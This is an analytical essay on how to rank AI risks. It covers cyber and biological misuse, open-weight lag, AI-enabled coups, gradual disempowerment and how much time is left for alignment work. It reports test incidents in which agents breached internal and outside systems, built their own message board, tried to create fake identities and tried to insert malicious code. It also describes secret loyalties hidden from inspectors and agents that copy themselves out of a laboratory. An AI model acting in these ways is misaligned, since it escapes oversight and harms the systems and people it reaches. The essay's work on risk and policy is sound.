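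Most cyber attacks need no laboratory or controlled materials, so AI can help with more of the steps. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), these users employed AI at every stage of an attack, and 67.3% of them used it to write malware or similar tools. The figures cover only people one company caught, and they don't measure damage. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic has also said that elaborate attacks no longer require sophisticated skills and that lone individuals can now pose threats that were impossible a year earlier.

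Controlled tests give a better idea of what the models can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Its developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, has published its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. GLM-5.2 kept pace with one of the best closed models of February 2026 until step 11 and then stalled. A run cost roughly $46, compared with about $85 for the closed model. The simulation had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be harder to attack.

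Defenders can use the same systems, and similar tools have helped them before. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years. Although anyone could download these tools, they have mainly strengthened defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. The adjustment was still painful. Kapoor and Narayanan recall a period when 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites, and they expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk this time.

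In August 2026 more than 100 companies that build and host AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in a letter that organisations had months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of the signatories sell security products, so a planner should give more weight to AISI's measurements than to the letter.

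### The resulting order

| Question | Biological attack | Cyber attack |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Could spread worldwide, and nobody can undo the deaths | Usually limited and repairable, but worse if power, water or hospitals fail for long |
| Capable actors | Few, mostly with training, though AI is adding to them | Many, and growing quickly |
| Steps that stay hard | Getting materials and equipment, and the laboratory work | Getting past active defenders, and sustaining a long operation |
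| Time until defenders catch up | Years for screening, disease detection and vaccine capacity | Days for large technology companies, perhaps years for a small hospital |

Given these answers, a planner whose main aim is to prevent catastrophe should put biology first. A biological attack is harder and fewer people could carry it out, but its worst outcome is so much larger that it outweighs both, and the defences take longest to build. Within biology, trained people with design models deserve more attention than beginners with chatbots, at least until a new trial shows larger gains for beginners.

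Cyber defence comes second in importance but is more urgent, because attacks are already happening and help for an under-defended hospital loses much of its value if it arrives a year late. Someone who cares mainly about likely harm in the next two years, rather than the worst case, would reasonably put cyber defence first.

### Defences downstream and at the model

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, also from the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model, where attackers try to use its output. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an employee a deceptive email to break into a company. The attacker might use AI to gather public information about the staff, choose whom to approach and write a persuasive message. None of these tasks is malicious in itself. The harmful plan exists only in the attacker's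 own software, so a request to the model for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether it is for marketing or fraud.

Training a model to refuse requests for emails that could be used in phishing would keep it from helping attackers, but it would also block honest marketers. Email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training all work against phishing regardless of who or what wrote the message. For biology, the equivalent defences are checks on people who buy dangerous materials or order synthetic DNA.

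Narayanan and Kapoor consider whether developers could give the model more context. They argue that to judge users' intentions, a model would need wide access to their personal data, and would become a target for thieves. They also warn that a model trained never to look for software flaws is useless to the people who fix them. They support training models to refuse, because it makes casual attacks harder, but would not rely on it.

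The phishing example favours their argument. Millions of people have honest reasons to want a persuasive email, but far fewer have honest reasons to want detailed help with a dangerous pathogen, and developers could verify many of those who do. Refusing help with pathogens therefore turns away fewer legitimate users and stops more misuse than refusing to write persuasive emails.

Developers also have safeguards other than refusal. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor an account over weeks, which supplies some of the context missing from a single request. Anthropic needed this kind of monitoring to ban 832 accounts. Developers can also limit who gets access. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that when OpenAI judged in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability, it initially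 restricted the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers.

Speed is another argument for restricting the model itself. One company can do that in a day, while downstream defence depends on thousands of organisations, many without a security team. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the United States government has a poor record of funding and coordinating downstream defence. Gounder finds gaps in both DNA screening and the federal rules on risky research, so the defences that Kapoor and Narayanan's argument depends on are partly missing in biology.

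These safeguards stop working once an equally capable model is free to download. AISI explains that the developer can then no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that anyone with the parameters can often easily undo its refusal training. Even without such changes, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or risky biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Open-weight models also help defenders. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used them to fend off an attack.

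### How long the head start lasts

The value of model-level safeguards therefore depends on how soon a matching open-weight model follows the release of a capable closed one. AISI estimates this lag for cyber attack, as do *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimates it for general ability.

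| Estimate | Date in 2026 | Ability | Open-weight models behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Lee and Barry | October | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General | 93 days, or 177 for the best US model |

Six to seven months is a sensible planning figure for cyber attack, because the October estimate is the most current. The lag in general ability is shorter, so using it for cyber would understate the time available. AISI had measured six to ten months through most of 2025, which suggested that open models were catching up. The October estimate does not show further narrowing, though Lee and Barry used a different test. SaferAI also puts GLM-5.2 only a few months behind in biology, but the evidence there is thinner.

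Limits on closed models delay attackers by about half a year, and both sides of the argument have to adjust to that. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that these limits can't keep a capability away from attackers for long. Half a year is still enough to find and repair flaws in widely used software, or to help the most exposed hospitals, but it is far too short to build a national system for screening DNA orders. If a downstream defence takes three years to build and the delay is six months, work has to begin two and a half years before the dangerous capability appears in a closed model, which for biology means starting now.

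The estimates are measured from public release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a developer that warns defenders before release can give them more time. But a government with its own strong private model does not have to wait for an open one.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

A recent case involved the use of both kinds of defence. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described the findings on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026).

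They had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The public first heard on 2 December, when three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use.

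The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and the statement does not name the affected algorithms. It does say that the weaknesses do not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. Defenders need this information most, because it lets organisations protect themselves by switching to those standards without knowing what is wrong with the old algorithms.

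Anthropic had handled an earlier discovery differently. In July its researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Anthropic published the details in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) because no system in use was at risk.

In December, secrecy allowed more time for the switch. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switches forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, which gives them just under seven months from the announcement. Open-weight models currently take about that long to catch up on cyber ability. Governments are slower. The UK still expects its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030. US federal deadlines run from 2030 to 2035 (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*), although the National Security Agency has told operators of the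 most sensitive networks to accelerate immediately.

The comparison with open-weight models is rough, because the companies found these weaknesses with models that nobody else can use, and skill at advanced mathematics may spread more slowly than ordinary hacking skill. The UK agency's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, sees no immediate threat and does not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. But two companies made such discoveries independently within months. Another laboratory with similar models might do the same now that it knows there is something to look for, so it would be unwise to assume four years of secrecy.

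The delay also can't protect messages that somebody has already copied. The National Security Agency says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read it later. Switching to new standards protects only what people send afterwards.

The case went as well as it did partly because a downstream defence was already under way. Post-quantum encryption protected about 70% of UK internet traffic by December. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green had called this an ideal time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing its encryption standards (quoted in Willison, 2026). Biology has no comparable replacement under way.

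General-purpose models made these discoveries, and the companies were not trying to build code-breaking tools. Misuse therefore belongs on the list even if a planner is confident that general agents will come first. If agents arrive early and diffusion is slow, attackers could use them before most hospitals, schools and public agencies have the AI tools to defend themselves.

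## If tools come first: power concentration and structural harm

Besides the damage that criminals and terrorists can do with narrow tools, a government or company could use them, often legally, to gain control over everyone else. Ordinary competition could also leave people worse off without anyone planning it. Narayanan and Kapoor call such harms systemic risks, and their examples include mass surveillance, inequality and the decline of the free press. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that if AI is a normal technology, these risks matter far more than the catastrophes that occupy most AI safety work. The harm comes from people and organisations pursuing their own interests, and AI amplifies weaknesses that society already has.

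This claim assumes slow and controllable progress, but part of it is still relevant to a planner who expects general agents to come first. Some of these harms require only tools, so they are a concern whatever the order. Others require agents that can replace nearly all human work.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is a single overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. The philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe requires such an event. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms that people usually regard as ethical or social problems build up until they pass critical thresholds.

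*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how disruptions could build up, each leaving society less able to recover, until some critical event sets off a catastrophe. A long power failure, for example, would do more damage in a country where people no longer believed official announcements and had no savings.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that their priorities roughly match Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, with two differences. Her account still relies heavily on hostile actors such as cyber attackers, whereas they worry about the present course of capitalism. They also doubt that these harms would be existential, though they consider them extremely serious. A planner who funds only work against existential risk would therefore spend less on systemic harms under their view than under hers.

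Accumulative and decisive risks can each arise whether tools or general agents come first. Social harms can keep accumulating after general agents arrive, and a coup is a decisive event that might not require such agents.

### Replacing the people whom rulers need

Anyone who seizes a country needs soldiers who will follow orders, officials who will keep the ministries running and workers who won't shut the economy down. Any of these groups can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, published by Forethought, describe three ways in which AI could remove this check:

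- Political or military leaders replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Someone at an AI developer trains a secret loyalty into a system. The system passes its security tests, the armed forces deploy it, and it then helps that person seize power.
- A few people in a government or an AI company have sole access to superhuman skill in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They use it to gain power until a coup is within reach.

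A government might automate the work of its guards, analysts and clerks to save money, with no plan to seize power. Each replacement leaves fewer people who could obstruct an illegal order, and control of the systems may pass to a handful of senior officials. One of them could later give such an order when nobody is left who could block it by refusing.

Partial automation can do much of this damage. Suppose a ruler needs ten commanders to obey an illegal order, and each independently has an 80% chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is about 11%. If obedient software replaces eight of them, the chance that the other two both obey is 64%. These figures are illustrative, and real commanders watch one another, so either refusal or obedience can spread. The risk also depends on whether the software obeys every order, since systems that reliably refused to help with a coup would be a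 stronger check than the people they replaced.

| What the ruler needs | What narrow tools can do | What general agents would add |
|---|---|---|
| To watch the population | Search footage, messages and payments for signs of opposition | Investigations that need little human direction |
| To use force | Let a few operators control many drones | Units that can act for weeks without people |
| To run the state | Process routine forms and payments | Nearly all office work, including the unexpected problems |
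| A hidden loyalty | Obey a secret command in one weapon or program | Wait, plan and conceal the loyalty from inspectors |
| A decisive lead over rivals | Superiority in one field, such as hacking | Superiority in many fields at once |

Davidson and his co-authors are mainly concerned with AI that is more broadly capable than humans. Judging by the table, this is probably because a small group with no existing power base would need general agents to do the work of a whole state. An incumbent already has most of the necessary people, and may need only enough surveillance and automated force to stop the rest from resisting. In a tools-first world, planners should therefore worry more about leaders who already hold office than about an unknown group inside an AI company. If agents come first and improve rapidly, the AI company becomes a greater danger, because its systems could be far ahead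 of everyone else's.

Preventing coups also overlaps with preventing misalignment. One participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting a coup with AI would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust those systems and could not easily use other people to control them.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

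A dispute in 2026 tested whether an AI developer can limit what a government does with its model. The US Department of War, as the defence department now calls itself, had been using Anthropic's Claude under a contract policy that still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both prohibitions mattered to both sides. The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses".

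The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives Anthropic's reasons. The company did not think Claude could reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it told the department that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". This is a serious problem for any rule that permits every lawful use, because the need for staff limits surveillance in practice, and tools that replace those staff remove that limit without any change in the law.

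On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke a law that could compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with it. Formal designations under two laws followed in March, and each was litigated in a different court.

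The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had punished it without first giving it a hearing. The law at issue covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The court found that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

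The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, 2 to 1, on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority applied a 2018 law on the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority accepted the department's concern that Claude might not perform as needed, and found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its views on regulation.

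According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered the point about access by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old ones. The majority held that good intentions made no difference, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought "manipulate" should cover only deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

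The two results are compatible because the laws define the risk differently, though the courts disagreed about the government's motive. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

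Even a complete victory would not let Anthropic decide how the military uses AI. The California court stressed that the department may choose its suppliers, and Hegseth had told the company that many others had never raised such concerns. One developer's refusal can delay a use of AI, but a government with other willing suppliers can go ahead. This complicates Davidson and his co-authors' advice to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Having several providers makes it harder for one company to hide a loyalty in all the AI the government uses, but it also makes it easier for the government to replace a company that objects on ethical grounds.

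The appeals ruling could also weaken another safeguard, training models to refuse to help with a coup. If motive is irrelevant, a developer that does this might also be "manipulating" a product to deny its function. Neither court decided that question, and a coup would not be a lawful use, but developers may become more cautious about building in refusals that a government could dislike.

The department also had a legitimate worry that a company able to halt a military operation whenever it objected would hold a power no voter had given it. Anthropic did not have the technical ability to do this, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had confirmed that it did not object to the operation that alarmed the department. Still, neither a private contract nor a Secretary's demand is a good substitute for a law, passed in public, on what the state may automate. Waiting for judges to set the limits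 is also risky, because they may be reluctant to intervene in an emergency, when a leader would find it easiest to claim new powers. When the appeals court declined in April to suspend the designation, it cited the danger of managing military procurement from the bench "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

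### Institutions that stop depending on people

People could lose control of their institutions without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people both because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people's work, taxes and cooperation. The influence people have from being needed is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it disappear.

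Their argument can be told as a chain:

1. Firms hand work and decisions to AI because it is cheaper and faster. Those that insist on strict human oversight lose business to those that don't.
2. Employers and students stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes people easier to replace.
3. Wages shrink as a share of income, and with them people's influence as customers. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%.
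4. The state comes to live on taxes from AI profits. It has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, as happens in some countries that live on oil revenue.
5. Automated police and soldiers remove the remaining need for public cooperation, and protest loses its force.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say over where the economy and the state are going. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials.

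The obvious remedies can concentrate power in the state instead. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Giving the state power to regulate AI-made propaganda could also help it control what citizens believe.

Narrow tools are enough to start the first two links in the chain, and they can also automate much of policing. But the large fall in wages requires AI to replace human thought across almost the whole economy. As long as AI can't do some important tasks, people can move into them and may even earn more, as they did after earlier waves of automation. Absolute disempowerment would also require AI to control a large part of physical production. The full process is therefore a danger only after both milestones. If agents come first but spread slowly, it can't happen until they do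 much of the economy's work.

Wages are also a poor warning sign. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete, so a planner who waited for average pay to fall would start late. The shortfall in American white-collar jobs might be an early sign, but nobody has yet shown that AI caused it.

### Competition that rewards unsafe choices

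Harm can also come from choices that are reasonable for each person who makes them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected her early enough for an emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared its sensitivity would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Calling the death an accident would leave out this pressure to disable the brake, which a better brake would not have removed.

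Zwetsloot and Dafoe look for such risks before they cause harm by asking how a technology changes people's incentives. It might create new ways to profit at the public's expense, force a choice between safety and performance, or make a contest look winner-take-all. Existing rivalries also affect how carefully people build and use the technology.

A small example shows how careful firms can end up with unsafe products. Suppose two firms can either test a product fully or skip some tests. The numbers are their profits:

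| | Firm B tests fully | Firm B skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests fully** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Firm A skips tests** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Each firm earns 1 more by skipping tests, whatever the other does. So both skip them and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had tested. Neither firm wants this result, and persuading just one of them to be more responsible would only cost that firm money.

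An expected penalty above 1 for skipping tests would reverse the incentive. If inspectors catch one offender in five, the fine must therefore exceed 5. The example assumes that both firms answer to the same inspectors, but rival countries do not share inspectors.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe worry that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence between countries. Better AI might help one country find another's missile submarines. The second country, afraid of losing its ability to retaliate, could put its weapons on higher alert or give its leaders less time to check a warning. Either step would raise the chance of a mistaken launch, even if every AI system worked as designed and neither side wanted war.

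None of this requires general agents, since a braking system and a submarine detector are both narrow tools. Agents would make competitive pressure more dangerous. A developer that skipped tests might release a system able to act against it, and a developer that hoped to start an intelligence explosion could easily believe that coming second was worthless. Competitive pressure therefore deserves attention whichever milestone comes first.

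### Would the harm last?

States and markets have adapted to disruptive technologies before. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the Industrial Revolution brought crowded cities, harsh working conditions and exploitation. Political movements arose in response, and unions and labour laws eventually made industrial work much less dangerous. A planner could conclude that society will adjust to AI in the same way, and that limited safety funding should go to other problems.

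The precedent is reassuring only while people keep the bargaining power that made those reforms possible. Factory owners needed workers, who could strike, and governments needed taxpayers and recruits. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could take this power away by doing the work itself. Narrow tools mostly would not, so in a world of such tools the precedent is a fairly strong objection to concerns about gradual disempowerment. It is a weaker objection to concerns about surveillance, because tools that help a government find strike organisers weaken the means by which earlier societies adjusted. Even successful adjustment took generations, and people were harmed in the meantime.

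It is also unclear why a drift away from human interests would become permanent. Voters, officials and shareholders who dislike the results can order a change of course if AI systems still do what people tell them. On this view, irreversible loss of control requires either misaligned agents that resist correction or a small group that benefits from the new arrangement and defends it.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that every AI system can follow its instructions while society as a whole drifts out of human control. A firm that puts people back in charge loses customers, and a state that does so falls behind its rivals. This explains why nobody would want to reverse course alone, but it doesn't show that firms and states could never do so together, especially with AI that helps them foresee the danger and negotiate. Kulveit and colleagues may be right that coordination would fail, but that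 is a claim about politics, and AI's ability to replace people doesn't establish it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions an assumption that the gradual accounts share, which is that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. AI depends on chip factories, power stations and investors, and a society with mass unemployment, failing institutions and angry voters might not sustain them. The disruption caused by AI could therefore slow its progress.

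With narrow tools alone, a surveillance state is the most plausible form of lasting harm, because some people would want to keep it and would have the means to suppress anyone who didn't. It is much easier to imagine gradual disempowerment becoming permanent with general agents.

### Countermeasures, costs and early signs of failure

Davidson and his co-authors recommend the first three measures below, and most of the others follow from the mechanisms above. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, so the measures against it are the least certain.

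| Harm | Countermeasure | Cost | Early sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure of power | Train models to refuse to help with a coup, and enforce rules against such use | Models may refuse lawful orders, and developers gain influence over the state | Senior staff can use versions without safeguards or records |
| Seizure of power | Let outsiders inspect systems for secret loyalties | Inspectors see military and company secrets, and may still miss a well-hidden loyalty | The armed forces deploy systems before the inspection ends |
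| Seizure of power | Give several institutions access to advanced systems, and buy from several suppliers | Higher spending, and more places from which others can steal a model | One office controls all the systems, or suppliers drop their limits after seeing a rival punished |
| Seizure of power | Require people in posts that control force, and protect those who refuse illegal orders | Slower and more expensive operations | A government automates the units most likely to disobey |
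| Loss of dependence on people | Track how many large decisions and how much spending AI handles without supervision | Companies must report sensitive information | Officials can't explain decisions without asking an AI system |
| Loss of dependence on people | Spread ownership of AI wealth, or tax it to support people | Lower returns for investors, and greater dependence on the state if it makes the payments | Revenue from AI profits grows while governments cut education |
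| Unsafe competition | Set common testing rules, with inspections and penalties | Slower releases, and paperwork that large firms can afford more easily | Firms shorten tests when a rival announces a product |
| Unsafe competition | Agree with rival states on limits for AI in nuclear warning and command | Each side must reveal something about its forces | Leaders have less time to check an alarm |

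Several of these measures disperse power, while many proposals to prevent misuse concentrate it, which is a conflict that policy will have to settle.

In a transformation-first world, state surveillance and automated force should get priority among these harms. The necessary tools are narrow, and opponents have the best chance of limiting them before a government relies on them. A planner with influence in a legislature could start with the gap that the Anthropic dispute exposed, by seeking limits on surveillance that apply regardless of how many people it takes to carry out.

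Unsafe competition is the next priority because it makes accidents more likely and gives governments and firms a reason to remove the human checks that guard against the other two harms. For gradual disempowerment, better measurement is worth funding now because it costs little and takes years to produce a useful trend. Expensive measures, such as reserving whole categories of work for people, can wait until AI is clearly taking over tasks faster than people can find new ones.

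## If general agents come first: how much time slow diffusion gives alignment work

The worked example gave general agents a 75% chance of arriving before AI transforms the economy. If they do, misalignment becomes a higher priority, because an agent that can plan across many kinds of work can also pursue an unintended goal across them, which a narrow tool mostly can't. Nobody yet has a reliable way to align such agents, so a planner needs to know how long researchers will have before an irreversible failure. Slow diffusion could give them decades if the danger comes from wide use, but it may give them no extra time if the danger can come from inside a developer.

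### Why AI might take decades to spread

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, divide technological change into four processes. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows. Faster invention does little to speed up the other three, because they depend on how quickly people and organisations change.

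Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Factory owners who installed electric power gained little from it until they redesigned whole factories around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. They could discover these changes only by experiment, one industry after another.

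Change is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, and a lost game harmed nobody. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop of practice and correction, but developers had to make each round safe enough for real roads before attempting a larger one, and the process took over two decades.

The hospital tool that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases shows why caution is reasonable. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it did well in testing by using information that would come too late to help a real patient. Hospitals find errors like this only once a tool is in use, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration give them further reason to go slowly.

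The last step matters most for alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's risks, like its benefits, arise mainly when people deploy it, so the speed of progress in methods does not directly determine when harm occurs. *AGI is not a milestone* supports this by distinguishing capability, which is what a system can do on a set task, from power, which is its ability to change the world around it. A system's power depends on whether people let it spend money, order materials or direct staff. Firms have commercial reasons to withhold such powers from a system they can't trust, and regulation can strengthen those reasons. On this account, general agents might exist for decades before they had much power, and alignment researchers could use that time to learn from failures in low-stakes jobs.

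The argument is persuasive about hospitals, courts and factories. But the precedent of electricity can't support the argument's last step, because a general agent, unlike a dynamo, might be able to design a better version of itself or break into other organizations' systems.

### The reply: a few fast adopters are enough

The AI Futures Project first disputes the slow timetable. Its example of doctors consulting ChatGPT suggests that a chatbot needs almost none of the installation and staff training that a sepsis predictor did. Fear of errors also seems to slow adoption less than the hospital example suggests. In 2025 an untested update led Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly withdrew Grok, and millions of people then went back to asking it questions.

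Self-driving cars have been slow to arrive, though a teenager learns to drive in a few months. The AI Futures Project infers from this that the delay came from how much data current AI needs, which better methods could reduce.

The economy as a whole may still take decades to adopt AI. But the AI Futures Project's forecast depends on adoption only by AI developers, governments and armed forces. The US defence department signed $800 million of contracts with four AI companies in mid-2025, over a year before the equivalent event in the *AI 2027* scenario.

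Developers are the most important of the three. They face little regulation, they understand AI better than any other user, and they can use their newest models in their own research without waiting for anyone else to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will speed up research so easily, partly because large fields tend to crowd around established ideas. AI researchers, for example, have stayed with one basic design, the transformer, for most of a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to increase gradually, without a single moment of take-off. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but a continuous process can still be extremely fast.

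The two camps disagree less about this than their reputations suggest. In their joint article for Asterisk, they agreed that a rapid rise in capability would be dangerous, and potentially catastrophic, if it happened in secret. Both therefore accept that progress inside a developer could matter before wide deployment, but they disagree about how likely that is.

### The shorter of two times

A planner can put both positions into one formula:

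time for alignment work = the shorter of (a) the time until wide deployment and (b) the time until systems inside a laboratory could cause irreversible harm

Both times are measured from the present. An agent could cause irreversible harm from inside a laboratory by, for example, copying itself onto so many outside computers that nobody can remove it, or corrupting the training of its successors in a way inspectors cannot detect.

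If wide deployment is 15 years away but dangerous laboratory systems are 2 years away, alignment researchers have 2 years. These values, like the others in the table, are illustrative.

| Years until wide deployment | Years until laboratory systems could cause irreversible harm | Years for alignment work |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 4 | 4 |
| 15 | 40 | 15 |

Doubling the laboratory time from 2 years to 4 doubles the time for research, but doubling the time until deployment from 15 years to 30 adds no research time. Evidence that the economy is adopting AI slowly is therefore reassuring only if a planner has good reason to think that the laboratory time is even longer than the time until deployment.

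Averaging the laboratory time before applying the formula also overstates how long researchers can expect to have. Suppose a planner thinks the laboratory time is equally likely to be 2 years or 20. Researchers would have 2 years in the first case and 15 in the second, an average of 8.5. Applying the formula to the average laboratory time of 11 years gives 11, because 11 is less than 15. Even a research programme designed for 8.5 years would have a 50% chance of being unfinished when time ran out.

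For alignment, the relevant date is when agents are first deployed somewhere a failure would be unrecoverable, not when they are widely deployed. That date may come years before AI shows up in productivity statistics. For example, an army could give agents control of weapons long before most offices use agents, and that one decision could do irreversible harm.

### Harm before release

In 2026 several AI systems caused harm outside their developers' computers while still in testing. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents breached the company's internal systems and then hacked into Hugging Face. Researchers later found that agents had built their own message board. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during cyber tests, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The actions included attempts to create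 fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

Between the end of July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four further incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power fits these cases quite well. The models gained power over outside systems because people had set up the tests wrongly, and proper isolation would have prevented it. Their practical conclusion holds up less well, because it relies on people to decide how much access an AI system gets, and here some of the most experienced developers gave their systems access by accident. The laboratory time in the formula therefore depends partly on how often testers make mistakes.

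None of this harm was irreversible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### How fast developers are automating research

If the 3.6-month doubling in task length that Kinniment and colleagues measured continued through the example's two years, task length would double about 6.7 times (24 ÷ 3.6). A 27-hour task horizon would grow about 100-fold, to roughly 2,700 hours, which is well over a year of full-time human work.

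The result depends heavily on how fast the horizon doubles. If each doubling took twice as long, the horizon would grow tenfold in two years, to about 270 hours. Even a 2,700-hour horizon on tasks with checkable answers would not necessarily make a system able to run a research programme.

Developers' own records are more directly relevant. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". This system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, only fifteen months after December 2026. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 standard workdays of effort for every workday of human labour in its research organisation.

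In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often agents finish research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that the share rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

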